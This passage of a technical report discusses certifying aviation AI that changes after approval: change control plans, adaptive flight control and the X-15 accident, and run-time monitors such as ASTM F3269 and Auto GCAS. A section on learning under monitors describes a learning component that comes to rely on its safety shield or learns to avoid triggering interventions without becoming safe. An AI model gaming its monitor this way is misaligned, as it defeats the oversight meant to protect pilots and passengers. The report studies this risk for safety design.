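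Few manufacturers have used these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For 72% of the plans, public documents covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share in a different set of devices, 28 of 168 (17%) in 2024.

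Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers are limiting the use of plans. One possible barrier is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying, and developers of new AI systems often cannot foresee how their systems will change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this limitation in its discussion of a proposal to introduce similar plans for medical devices in the EU.

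### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a comparable exception. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

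This exception is wider than the FDA's in that it expressly covers learning after release, but it is also much vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about the permitted changes. A provider that wrote "the model will improve through use" would clearly have said too little.

Aircraft manufacturers cannot rely on the exception directly, because Article 43 is outside the section of the Act that aviation rules must take into account. EASA would have to write its own rule.

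### What an aviation version would need

An aviation plan could keep the FDA's three parts. For the approach adviser, the permitted change might be retraining on new recordings while keeping the inputs, architecture and operational design domain the same. The protocol would set maximum failure and regression rates for each situation and require a perfect score on the critical cases. The impact assessment would cover the pilots and the other cockpit equipment as well as the network.

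The pass marks would have to be far stricter than Fibresolve's. The adviser is allowed only 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, and Fibresolve's margin of ten percentage points is 1,000 times as large as that. A test on 300 cases could not show that the adviser meets such a strict limit.

Correct answers are also harder to establish in aviation. Doctors had tissue samples for 94.7% of the patients in the Fibresolve study, but nobody finds out whether an abandoned approach would have ended in a safe landing. An aviation plan would have to specify who judges those approaches, what information they see and how they settle disagreements. Otherwise, one group of experts might pass an update that another would fail.

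Authorities in different countries would also need to accept the same plan. If the FAA accepted it and EASA did not, the version on board could depend on where the airline had registered the aircraft. For these reasons, the first plans should cover functions at design assurance level D, where a mistake in the plan would do little harm.

### Many small steps

Even under a careful plan, a series of small, permitted changes may produce a system that no authority would have approved in one step. Suppose the plan allows each update to raise the adviser's failure rate by up to 10% over the previous version. With four updates a year, the rate after two years could be 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times the original. Successive revisions of MCAS on the 737 MAX showed that conventional software has the same problem.

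One solution is to compare every update with a fixed reference version, normally the one the authority examined in full. The 10% allowance then applies to the total change since approval. US law has a similar rule for medical devices. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the FDA must use the existing device as it was before any changes made under that device's change plan. A new device therefore cannot be cleared by comparison with changes that reached the market without a separate review. The rule does not require manufacturers to test their own updates against the original version, so the plan has to include that requirement.

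A fixed reference version becomes less useful with age. After five years, the adviser may serve airports for which version 1 was never suitable, where being no worse than version 1 would mean little. The plan therefore also needs absolute limits on failure, and the engineers still have to compare each new version with the best earlier one to check for forgetting.

Another reply is to limit cumulative change, including changes that do not count as failures. Engineers could measure the share of test approaches on which two versions give different advice. If they use the same approaches each time, the difference D between version 1 and the latest version cannot exceed the sum of the differences at each step:

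D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If each update changes the advice on 1% of approaches, five updates together change it on at most 5%. The manufacturer could keep a running total and return to the authority when it reaches an agreed figure. The total may be higher than the actual change, because one update can reverse another, but comparing the current version directly with version 1 would give the true value.

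A limit on accumulated change also counts improvements. That is reasonable up to a point, since pilots have to adjust to corrected advice too, but it should not delay an urgent safety fix. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a full review rather than an automatic ban on further updates. US aviation rules already provide a basis for this, because the FAA must consider all previous relevant design changes when it decides whether a new one is significant. The rules give no method for measuring accumulated change in a neural network, so the plan would have to define one. If the latest version passed the full review, it would become the new reference, and the running total would restart from zero.

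## Systems that learn during flight

A change plan relies on checking each version at its release, but a system that learns in flight changes without a release. Engineers have nevertheless flown such systems since the 1950s. These adaptive flight controllers adjust their own settings while they steer the aircraft, and they are far simpler than the neural network in the approach adviser. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, the learning in some of these controllers cannot make the aircraft unstable.

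Aircraft handle differently at different speeds and altitudes. Many flight controllers deal with this through gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate settings for many flight conditions beforehand and the computer looks them up during flight. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) does not count gain scheduling as adaptation. An adaptive controller measures how well the aircraft is responding and revises its settings to match, so it can also respond to changes that engineers did not plan for, such as damage to a wing.

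### Model-reference adaptive control

In model-reference adaptive control, the computer continually compares the aircraft with a reference model, which is a calculation of how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's command r:

dxₘ/dt = Aₘxₘ + Bₘr

Here xₘ is the desired motion, such as a rate of roll, and Aₘ and Bₘ determine how quickly it follows the command. The tracking error is the difference between the actual motion x and the desired motion:

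e = x − xₘ

The aircraft departs from the model because of effects that the engineers did not get exactly right. The method assumes that these effects have the form Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of known quantities, such as speed, and W is a list of unknown weights, one for each quantity. The controller keeps an estimate of the weights, Ŵ, and uses it to cancel the unwanted effects. It revises the estimate by an update law:

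dŴ/dt = Γφ(x)eᵀPB

A weight changes quickly when both the tracking error and the matching quantity in φ(x) are large, because that quantity is then likely to have contributed to the error. Γ sets the speed of learning, B describes how the controls affect the motion, and P is a fixed matrix that engineers calculate from the reference model.

The stability proof uses a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers define a quantity V, similar to stored energy, that is zero only when all the errors are zero. They then show that it never increases. With a single weight, the algebra is short. If w̃ is the error in the estimated weight, the tracking error follows

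de/dt = −ae − bφw̃

where a is positive because the reference model is stable. Define

V = pe² + w̃² ÷ γ

With the update law dŵ/dt = γφepb, the two terms containing w̃ cancel:

dV/dt = 2pe(−ae − bφw̃) + 2w̃φepb = −2ape²

The result is never positive, so V cannot grow, and the tracking error stays within a limit set by the starting conditions. V also keeps falling as long as there is any tracking error. Since V cannot fall below zero, the error must eventually approach zero if the commands are bounded. The same cancellation works for many weights at once.

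For example, suppose p is 1 and the aircraft starts with no tracking error but with a weight that is wrong by 3. If γ is 1, V starts at 9 and the tracking error can never exceed 3. If γ is 100, V starts at 0.09 and the error can never exceed 0.3. In theory, then, faster learning is better because it lowers the limit on the error.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the tracking error disappears, but the weights may still be wrong. Suppose the true unwanted effect is 0.3x + 1, and the aircraft flies steadily at x = 2, where the effect is 1.6. A controller that has learned 0.8x + 0 also gets 1.6, so it has no tracking error and stops learning. If x then rises to 5, the true effect is 2.5, but the controller corrects for 4.0. It can learn both weights only if the flight varies enough, a condition control engineers call persistent excitation. An hour of smooth cruising may not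 meet that condition.

Real aircraft also violate the assumptions. Sensors, computers and hydraulics add delay, so the controller responds to an error that has already changed. In the simplest case, the controller reduces the error at a rate of k times its value τ seconds earlier, and the error oscillates with growing amplitude if kτ exceeds π/2. With a delay of a tenth of a second, k must stay below about 16 per second to prevent this. Bending of the structure, which the reference model usually leaves out, can cause similar oscillations.

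Fast learning is risky in practice. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a variant called L1 adaptive control, which is designed so that the speed of learning does not affect the margin of stability. Its guarantees still depend on assumptions about the aircraft. Other guarantees depend on how the pilot flies. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that the motion stays bounded if the commands change slowly enough. A pilot avoiding a collision may not meet that condition.

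### The X-15 accident

The MH-96 was an adaptive controller on one of the three X-15s, rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space. It had a reference model and adjusted gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded to a tracking error. It raised each gain until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, and lowered it if the oscillation grew past a preset size. It did not estimate weights and had no stability proof of the kind above.

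NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and reports that the aircraft responded in nearly the same way across a very wide range of speeds and altitudes. During re-entry, the MH-96 adaptive controller damped oscillations earlier than the fixed controllers on the other two aircraft did. But pilots generally did not notice when an electronic part failed, partly because the gain changed to compensate. This is convenient during a flight, but it means a fault that would otherwise be visible can become latent.

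The main weakness was that the MH-96 relied on the size of one oscillating signal, which other things could alter. Electrical noise or the pilot's stick movements could lower the gain when it should have stayed high. A large command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose beyond its stable limit. The control surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as they could move. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in one could remove control of the other. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

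On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 above 260,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he seems to have responded to it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good. Just under four minutes after launch, the aircraft entered a spin.

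The spin ended after 29 seconds, with the aircraft in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces from one limit to the other. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction. So the adaptive controller removed the chance of recovery after the spin had ended, though it did not start the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.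 So few crewed vehicles have used such controllers that the absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence of their safety.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 accident by reducing one tail surface's effectiveness by 80%. The aircraft's MH-96 controller could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre. When a control surface saturates, meaning it has reached its limit, that limit causes part of the tracking error. The modern controller calculates that part and learns only from the rest.

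Dydek and colleagues' simulation cannot support their conclusion that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. The 80% loss was an assumption about the electrical fault's effect, and they replaced the pilot with an automatic controller, so the simulation left out the misread instrument and the reassuring radio calls. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* and found that electrical and instrument failures had substantially affected the pilot's decisions.

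### NASA's F-15 tests

NASA later put a learning neural network on a modified F-15 fighter as part of its Intelligent Flight Control System programme. The aim, according to Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, was to improve an aircraft's chances of surviving extreme changes in how it behaves. The basic controller calculated the control movements needed to follow a reference model, and the network added corrections based on the tracking error, without first identifying what had failed. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that the network learned in real time during flights with simulated failures in 2006.

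Software produced the failures, so nothing on the aircraft was broken. One made the canards, small surfaces near the nose, respond to the aircraft's angle to the airflow in a way that reduced its pitch stability. The other froze one side of the horizontal tail. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without the learning, and rated the handling on a standard scale. The goal was for the learning to improve handling by one full level.

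The network helped with the loss of stability. Bosworth reports that its weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. However, the aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted, so the simulated failure was milder than the engineers intended.

When the tail surface was frozen, the first network gave little or no benefit and made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections make the motion worse. The pilot and the network were both adapting to the failure and reacting to each other's corrections. The Lyapunov proof does not rule out such oscillation because it treats the pilot's command as an outside input. NASA designed an improved controller to reduce the oscillations, and it performed significantly better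 in later flights, though these covered only a few preselected failures at subsonic speeds.

### What adaptation does to software certification

Wilkinson and colleagues did their study for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. Their example was a flight controller that adapts only after a trigger, such as a detected failure, and they compared it with the objectives of DO-178C and its predecessor.

The objectives that depend on testing are the hardest to meet. Each learned setting can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range. Testers may not know what output to expect, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far. Structural coverage does not show which learned states the tests have reached. Learning also makes it harder to rule out unintended behaviour and to find the longest time a calculation could take. Other objectives, such as following coding standards,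 may be no harder to meet than usual.

The researchers therefore want to rely less on testing and more on formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a required property. They also set five safety objectives for the whole system. The last column of the table below relates each objective to experience with the X-15.

| Objective | Proposed means | Related problem on the X-15 |
|---|---|---|
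| Show during development that learning is stable and settles | A mathematical proof with stated assumptions | Large commands could make the control loop unstable |
| Keep it stable in flight | Limits on inputs and learned values, with a fallback | The gain could rise above its stable limit |
| Adapt only when appropriate | A trigger, such as a detected failure | Adams apparently left the MH-96 engaged after switching to manual control |
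| Avoid jolts when adaptation starts or stops | A gradual transition; learning begins before the adaptive part takes control | During development, a sharp stick movement could briefly switch off the control rockets |
| Avoid learning from noise | A dead band, so that small errors cause no learning | Electrical noise lowered the gain |

Wilkinson and colleagues believe that this approach fits within existing regulations. The FAA was less confident, suggesting in its later roadmap that learning systems may need new regulations. The study gives reason for doubt, because the approach depends on techniques that did not exist at the time. Engineers would need a way to sort the infinitely many learned states into a manageable number of groups, each made up of states that behave alike, and a way to measure how many of those states their analysis had covered. The researchers also left part of their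 review of the objectives unfinished and recommended a demonstration on a real system.

### Why the proof does not carry over to deep networks

In the Lyapunov proof, the terms containing the weight error cancel because the weights multiply φ(x) directly. In a deep network, the weights in the earlier layers also change φ(x), so the terms no longer cancel.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b × x, while the correct output is 6x. The weights a = 2 and b = 3 are correct, and so are a = −2 and b = −3. Halfway between these two pairs, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Learning can also get stuck there. Changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output, so the usual training rule leaves both at zero. The proof assumed a single set of correct weights and measured the distance to it, but this network has more than one.

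Engineers can recover much of the proof by training a deep network on the ground and letting only its last layer change in flight. The frozen layers then supply φ(x), and the last layer's weights enter the equations directly. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology flew a small drone in a wind tunnel with a controller of this kind, Neural-Fly, which they published in 2022. In 2025, Guanqi He, Yogita Choudhary and Guanya Shi presented a method that adjusts every layer in flight, with its own stability guarantee, and tested it on a small drone in strong wind. Such guarantees cover how closely the drone follows its path, under assumptions about the disturbances.

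Simpler adaptive controllers have gone further towards operational use. Wilkinson and colleagues list one in production for a guided bomb and others on small-scale uncrewed aircraft, but none on a commercial aircraft as of 2016. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes plans to give the Space Launch System, a large rocket, an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15.

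A flight controller can measure its tracking error many times a second, but the approach adviser has no reference model of good advice, and so no error e to put into the update law. This problem is more basic than the depth of the adviser's network. Stability would not be enough either, because the adviser could settle smoothly on a bad rule.

### Approving the learning process

To approve a learning process, an authority would need evidence that every version the process can reach is acceptable. The controller in the FAA-sponsored study is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same result. If the approach adviser were also deterministic, and the airline kept the adviser's starting weights and a log of its training data, engineers could reconstruct the version on board for any landing. That would restore a form of configuration control, but it would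 not show that the version was safe.

Bounds can limit how far and how fast a system changes. Suppose the adviser may learn only one number, the excess speed at which it warns. This number starts at 15 knots, must stay between 13 and 17, and may move by no more than 0.1 knots per landing. Even if every update is wrong, the adviser needs 20 landings to reach a limit, and the manufacturer can test the whole range before approval. With ten such numbers, there are 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values. Testing each combination with 30,000 failure-free trials would take about 31 million trials, which only a simulator could run.

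Limits on individual weights work poorly in a large network because small changes can add up. If 10,000 weights feed into one unit, each multiplying an input of 1, a change of 0.001 in every weight can shift the total by 10. It makes more sense to limit how far the system's advice may differ from the approved version's on a fixed set of approaches, although that limit doesn't cover approaches outside the set.

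The adviser should learn only from readings that pass independent checks. It could discard any approach during which two speed sensors disagreed or the aircraft recorded an electrical fault like the one on the X-15. A dead band, a range within which small errors are ignored, would keep it from adjusting to noise. None of these checks removes the bias that abandoned approaches introduce, so experts would still have to supply some of the right answers.

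**Checks before a change takes effect.** The adviser could apply each proposed change to a copy of itself, test the copy on stored approaches and adopt the change only if the copy passed. The checks would have to be very good because there would be so many changes. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 is harmful and the checks catch 99% of those. A fleet making 1,200 approaches a day, with a change proposed after each, would adopt a harmful change about every 83 days. If each of the fleet's 200 aircraft instead proposed one change a night, and the same share were harmful, the fleet would adopt a harmful change about every 500 days. Waiting until night would lose little, since the adviser does not need to learn during an approach.

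The aircraft should always carry an approved version of the adviser as a restart state, and the crew should know when the adviser has returned to it. This works well for an adviser, because the pilots can land without it. It works less well for a controller on a damaged aircraft, because the approved version may no longer be able to keep the aircraft under control. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that for controllers that directly adjust their own control settings, engineers may be unable to define either safe bounds or a usable fallback. Approval would then depend entirely on analysis completed before the flight.

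Such a controller may still be justified as a last resort, since it can do little harm if the aircraft is already out of control. But the trigger must be reliable. If the trigger activates the controller by mistake once in 100,000 flight hours, and the controller then causes the loss of a healthy aircraft one time in 100, the result is one loss in ten million hours. That is a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

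## Run-time limits on a component that may change

Engineers can limit what any version of a component is able to do, instead of showing that every version is safe. In run-time assurance, the AI component proposes an action, and a run-time monitor checks whether that action would keep the aircraft within safe limits. If not, a switch transfers control to a simpler function that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

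The approach adviser's monitor could be a short list of rules. It would pass advice to continue to the pilots only if the aircraft was no more than 20 knots too fast, was descending at less than 1,000 feet per minute and had enough runway to stop. Otherwise the display would show "go around", whatever the network had advised.

### The safe region and the time to recover

The standards body ASTM International sets out this architecture in its standard F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced a first version from 2017. The standard defines an outer boundary, called the predefined bounds, and an inner one, called the trigger threshold. The predefined bounds mark the limits of the safe region, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. When the aircraft crosses the trigger threshold, the monitor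 switches to the recovery function. The gap between the two boundaries must leave time to detect the problem, switch and complete the recovery.

For example, suppose an aircraft must stay at least 100 feet above the ground. It is descending at v feet per second, detection and switching take t seconds, and the recovery then slows the descent by a feet per second every second. The lowest safe trigger height is:

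h = 100 + v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

With v = 50, t = 1 and a = 8, the recovery must start at 306 feet. If a pilot has to fly the recovery and the delay grows to five seconds, it must start at 506 feet. If retraining led the component to descend at 80 feet per second, the recovery would have to start at 580 feet even with a one-second delay. A threshold fixed at 306 feet would then let the aircraft hit the ground. A monitor that recalculates the height from the current descent rate avoids this problem. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

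The system is protected only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. ASTM calls this region the coverage, and designers must keep the system inside it. If the adviser's stopping-distance rule is valid only for dry runways, wet runways are outside the coverage, however well the network handles them. Designers must also prevent rapid switching between the network and the recovery function. For example, the adviser's monitor could switch to the recovery function at 20 knots of excess speed and switch back only when the excess falls below 15 knots.

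### Why the idea suits changing systems

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the approach to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems while they run. Lui Sha described it in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex was therefore meant to allow change from the start. Engineers could try a new controller because a trusted one was ready to take over.

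The adviser's rules about speed, descent and runway do not refer to the network's weights, so the tests of those rules remain valid after retraining as long as the aircraft and the operation stay the same. One aim of the standard's 2021 edition is to let manufacturers upgrade the unverified component with as little change as possible to the existing approval. An FAA software specialist contributed an example for the standard in which an autopilot keeps learning in flight. A conventional function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can disengage both. The example illustrates the architecture and does not amount to FAA acceptance of learning autopilots.

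Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the fixed parts need the same design assurance level as the function they protect. If bad landing advice would be hazardous, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level B, which is far more realistic for a few rules than for a neural network. The UK's Military Aviation Authority also suggests using conventionally developed monitors to make the AI part less critical. ASTM wrote its standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but says parts of it may apply to crewed ones.

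### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. In its account of the system, ASTM treats the pilot as the unverified component. The comparison is apt because a pilot's behaviour also changes with experience and fatigue, and the monitor works without predicting that behaviour.

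Before the system entered service, a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by one of the developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, at a time when more than 600 F-16s carried it. That count is several years old. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives another developer's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

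The rescues are good evidence that a monitor can protect against an unpredictable controller, although a count of rescues leaves out needless activations and crashes the monitor failed to prevent. The task is also unusually well suited to a monitor, since the hazard is on a map and one manoeuvre nearly always works. Even for this task, the protective system has kept changing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test crews have continued to check fixes for problems found in the field. The Air Force was still upgrading the system in 2026.

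### Safety nets for neural networks

A more ambitious method aims to make a network's output correct in every situation, not just to keep the aircraft within limits. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, check a network against a complete table of right answers and store every case it gets wrong. In operation, the software checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The researchers tried the method on the experimental horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems described earlier.

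| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and stored corrections | About 5 MB | About 234 MB |

Both systems would fit on current aircraft computers, whereas the researchers estimate that the full ACAS X table needs 4 GB or more. They conclude that even a poor network can be certifiable, because the stored corrections make up for its errors, although this takes more memory.

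The comparison with ACAS X is too generous, because the experimental systems cover far fewer situations. Listing the right instruction for each situation, at one byte each, would take only about 2 MB for one system and 36 MB for the other, so the networks save no memory here, though the researchers estimate that better storage could shrink the vertical system to about 21 MB. The method might be worthwhile at full scale, where each part of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations, but they did not test that.

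The guarantee also applies only to the listed situations. The software rounds a real height or speed to the nearest listed value, and the study leaves proof for the values in between to future work. Agreement with the table makes the system safe only if the table itself is safe.

The stored corrections are valid for only one set of weights, so they may no longer be valid once the network changes. Rechecking is practical after retraining on the ground, because engineers could cover all 36.5 million vertical situations in about half an hour at the speed the researchers measured on a workstation. If the network learned in flight, its first adjustment could create errors that the stored corrections don't cover. The method would not work for the approach adviser in either case, because nobody has a complete table of right answers for landings.

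### When the component and the monitor fail together

Suppose the adviser gives unsafe advice once in 10,000 approaches, and the monitor misses one such case in 1,000. Unsafe advice then reaches the pilots at a rate of:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million approaches

The example fleet makes 438,000 approaches a year, so this would happen about once in 23 years. But the calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail on the cases that mislead the network. If 5% of the unsafe cases defeat both, the rate is:

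1/10,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) ≈ 5 in a million approaches

That is about fifty times worse, or roughly twice a year for the same fleet. Improving the monitor so that it missed only one in a million of the other cases would reduce the total by only about 2%.

A shared sensor can easily cause such a joint failure. If the speed reading is 20 knots too low, a dangerously fast approach looks normal to both the network and the speed rule. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a learned monitor that is exposed to this problem because it takes the same inputs as the component it checks. Nuclear plants have had similar trouble with digital controls. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern there is software faults common to identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. Even different designs can share mistakes, as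 the earlier experiments with independently written programs showed. The adviser's monitor should therefore use separate sensors where possible, and preferably physical rules rather than a second network.

Retraining a component can also make an unchanged monitor less effective. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a self-driving car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training could make the controller safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe.

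The adviser could show the same effect. Suppose that in 10 million approaches, version 1 gives unsafe advice 1,000 times and the monitor misses one case, which reaches the pilots. Version 2 gives unsafe advice only 500 times, but the monitor misses five cases. For this to happen, retraining must have introduced new errors of a kind that the monitor cannot detect. The manufacturer therefore has to test each new version together with the monitor, even though the monitor's code and tests are unchanged.

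### Needless interventions

A monitor that rejected all advice would block all unsafe advice, but it would also make the adviser useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) proposes measuring how much danger a monitor removes, how much danger remains and how much useful performance is lost.

Suppose the adviser's monitor rejects safe advice once in 1,000 approaches. The fleet would have about 438 needless interventions a year and 44 justified ones, so about nine in ten interventions would be needless. Pilots might soon learn to ignore the monitor. The manufacturer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000 to make needless interventions no more common than justified ones.

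Moving the trigger threshold closer to the outer limit would reduce false alarms but leave less time to recover. Auto GCAS can trigger at the last moment because its pull-up is fast and automatic. The adviser's monitor has to allow time for the pilots to respond, so it must trigger earlier and will raise more false alarms. ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the figure to them.

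### Learning that pushes against the limits

A monitor can enforce a safety limit while a component learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a "shield" that corrects an action only if the action would violate a written specification. The specification holds throughout learning if the shield's model of the environment is accurate.

However, the learning component may come to depend on the protection, as *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns. If the monitor turns every dangerous action into a harmless one, the component gets little feedback that would teach it to stop. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) considers this dependence acceptable if the filter stays in use, but that is too optimistic for a monitor that sometimes fails. If the adviser's unsafe advice rose from 1 in 10,000 approaches to 1 in 100,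 and the monitor still missed one case in 1,000, unsafe advice would reach pilots a hundred times as often.

One remedy is to treat each intervention as an error during training. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) describes a controller that learns to avoid actions that activate its safety controller. But this rewards the component for avoiding interventions, which is not quite the same as being safe. An adviser might learn that advice to continue at 19 knots of excess speed never counts as an error, even on a short, wet runway where that speed is too fast.

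The training penalty should therefore start well inside the limit and depend on the conditions. The manufacturer could also set a ceiling on the rate of interventions. If the fleet normally has 44 justified interventions a year and then has ten in a week, the aircraft should stop learning and return to the approved version. Slower trends would need months of monitoring across the fleet.

### The FAA's three questions

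In its roadmap, the FAA lists three questions about run-time assurance that researchers still need to answer.

*Was the evaluation model designed correctly?* The evaluation model is the calculation a monitor uses to decide whether the system is safe. Engineers can check it thoroughly when it describes simple physics, such as the height an aircraft loses in a pull-up. For other models, the evidence is weaker. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues observe in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that existing designs tend to intervene too much and can, in principle, still allow safety violations. Their method guarantees safety in simulations and leaves the experimental controller in charge for longer, but the guarantee depends on accurate aircraft models. An inaccurate model can also make a shield intervene unnecessarily, according to *Adaptive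 Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020). Zheng and colleagues note that a threshold set through testing is not a formal guarantee, and that a monitor can detect only problems that show up in the data it receives.

*Why is the secondary system only a backup, if it can guarantee safe performance?* The secondary system is usually safe but not very useful. An aircraft that went around on every approach would never land, and Auto GCAS cannot fly a mission. Zheng and colleagues describe this as deliberately trading capability for predictability. The FAA's question is a good argument for leaving the AI out when the backup can do the whole job, as the plain list of instructions could in the two collision-avoidance examples.

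Some tasks lack a simple monitor or a safe fallback. If the no-entry sign detector mentioned earlier misses a sign, a monitor can catch the error only by finding the sign itself or by using an accurate airport map. A system that transcribes radio calls may replace one valid altitude with another, and no simple rule will detect the mistake. Even a go-around is a poor fallback for an aircraft nearly out of fuel. Run-time assurance can support the safety case in these cases, but it cannot replace evidence that the AI component works.

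The FAA has not said how reliable the secondary system must be, but the safety target implies a figure. Reducing unsafe cases from 1 in 10,000 approaches to 1 in 10 million requires the monitor and recovery function together to fail in no more than 1 unsafe case in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 unsafe cases without a failure. The fleet would need 68 years to encounter that many, and a simulator would need to run about 30 million ordinary approaches to produce them. Searching for unsafe cases would be faster but, as with adaptive stress testing, would not give a failure rate. Engineers would also have to collect new cases after each retraining, because the new version makes different mistakes. The tests of the recovery manoeuvre would remain valid as long as they covered every state the new version could put the aircraft into.

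## Training crews for a system that will change

Even with a good monitor, pilots have to know when the current version of the approach adviser gives a warning and what it means when it doesn't. Aviation already retrains pilots when equipment changes, but its method depends on someone being able to list the changes.

### How training follows the design

A type rating is an entry on a pilot's certificate showing that they have passed the training and tests for one type of aircraft. In the United States, the captain of any large or jet-powered aeroplane needs one. The rating does not expire, so other rules require airline pilots to return for recurrent training and checks, and to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

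The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes how a board of FAA staff decides how much existing training still applies when a manufacturer produces a new variant. The board lists how the variant differs from a base aircraft in design and manoeuvres. If the differences look small, it may test directly whether the two are equivalent for the pilot. Otherwise, pilots compare how the two aircraft handle. If the handling is too different, the variant needs a full course of its own. If it is similar enough, a group of pilots takes the manufacturer's proposed differences training, and the board tests whether the training worked. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that evaluations of airliners must now include pilots from both US and foreign carriers, under a reform Congress ordered after the 737 MAX accidents.

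The board then sets one level for training and another for checking, each from A to E. E is the most demanding, the reverse of design assurance levels. Variants under one type certificate share a type rating if their training differences do not exceed Level D. Up to that level, the FAA usually lets pilots count training, checks and recent experience on one model towards a related one, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2007). For example, it allowed credit for recent experience across the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 because they handle similarly. The last column of the table applies the levels to the approach adviser.

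| Level | Training | Check afterwards | Change to the adviser that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Written notice for self-study | None at the time | Slightly different wording on the display |
| B | Lecture, video or computer lesson | Oral or written test | Speed warning starts at 20 knots too fast instead of 15 |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | Exercise on such a device | New controls for viewing and deleting stored notes |
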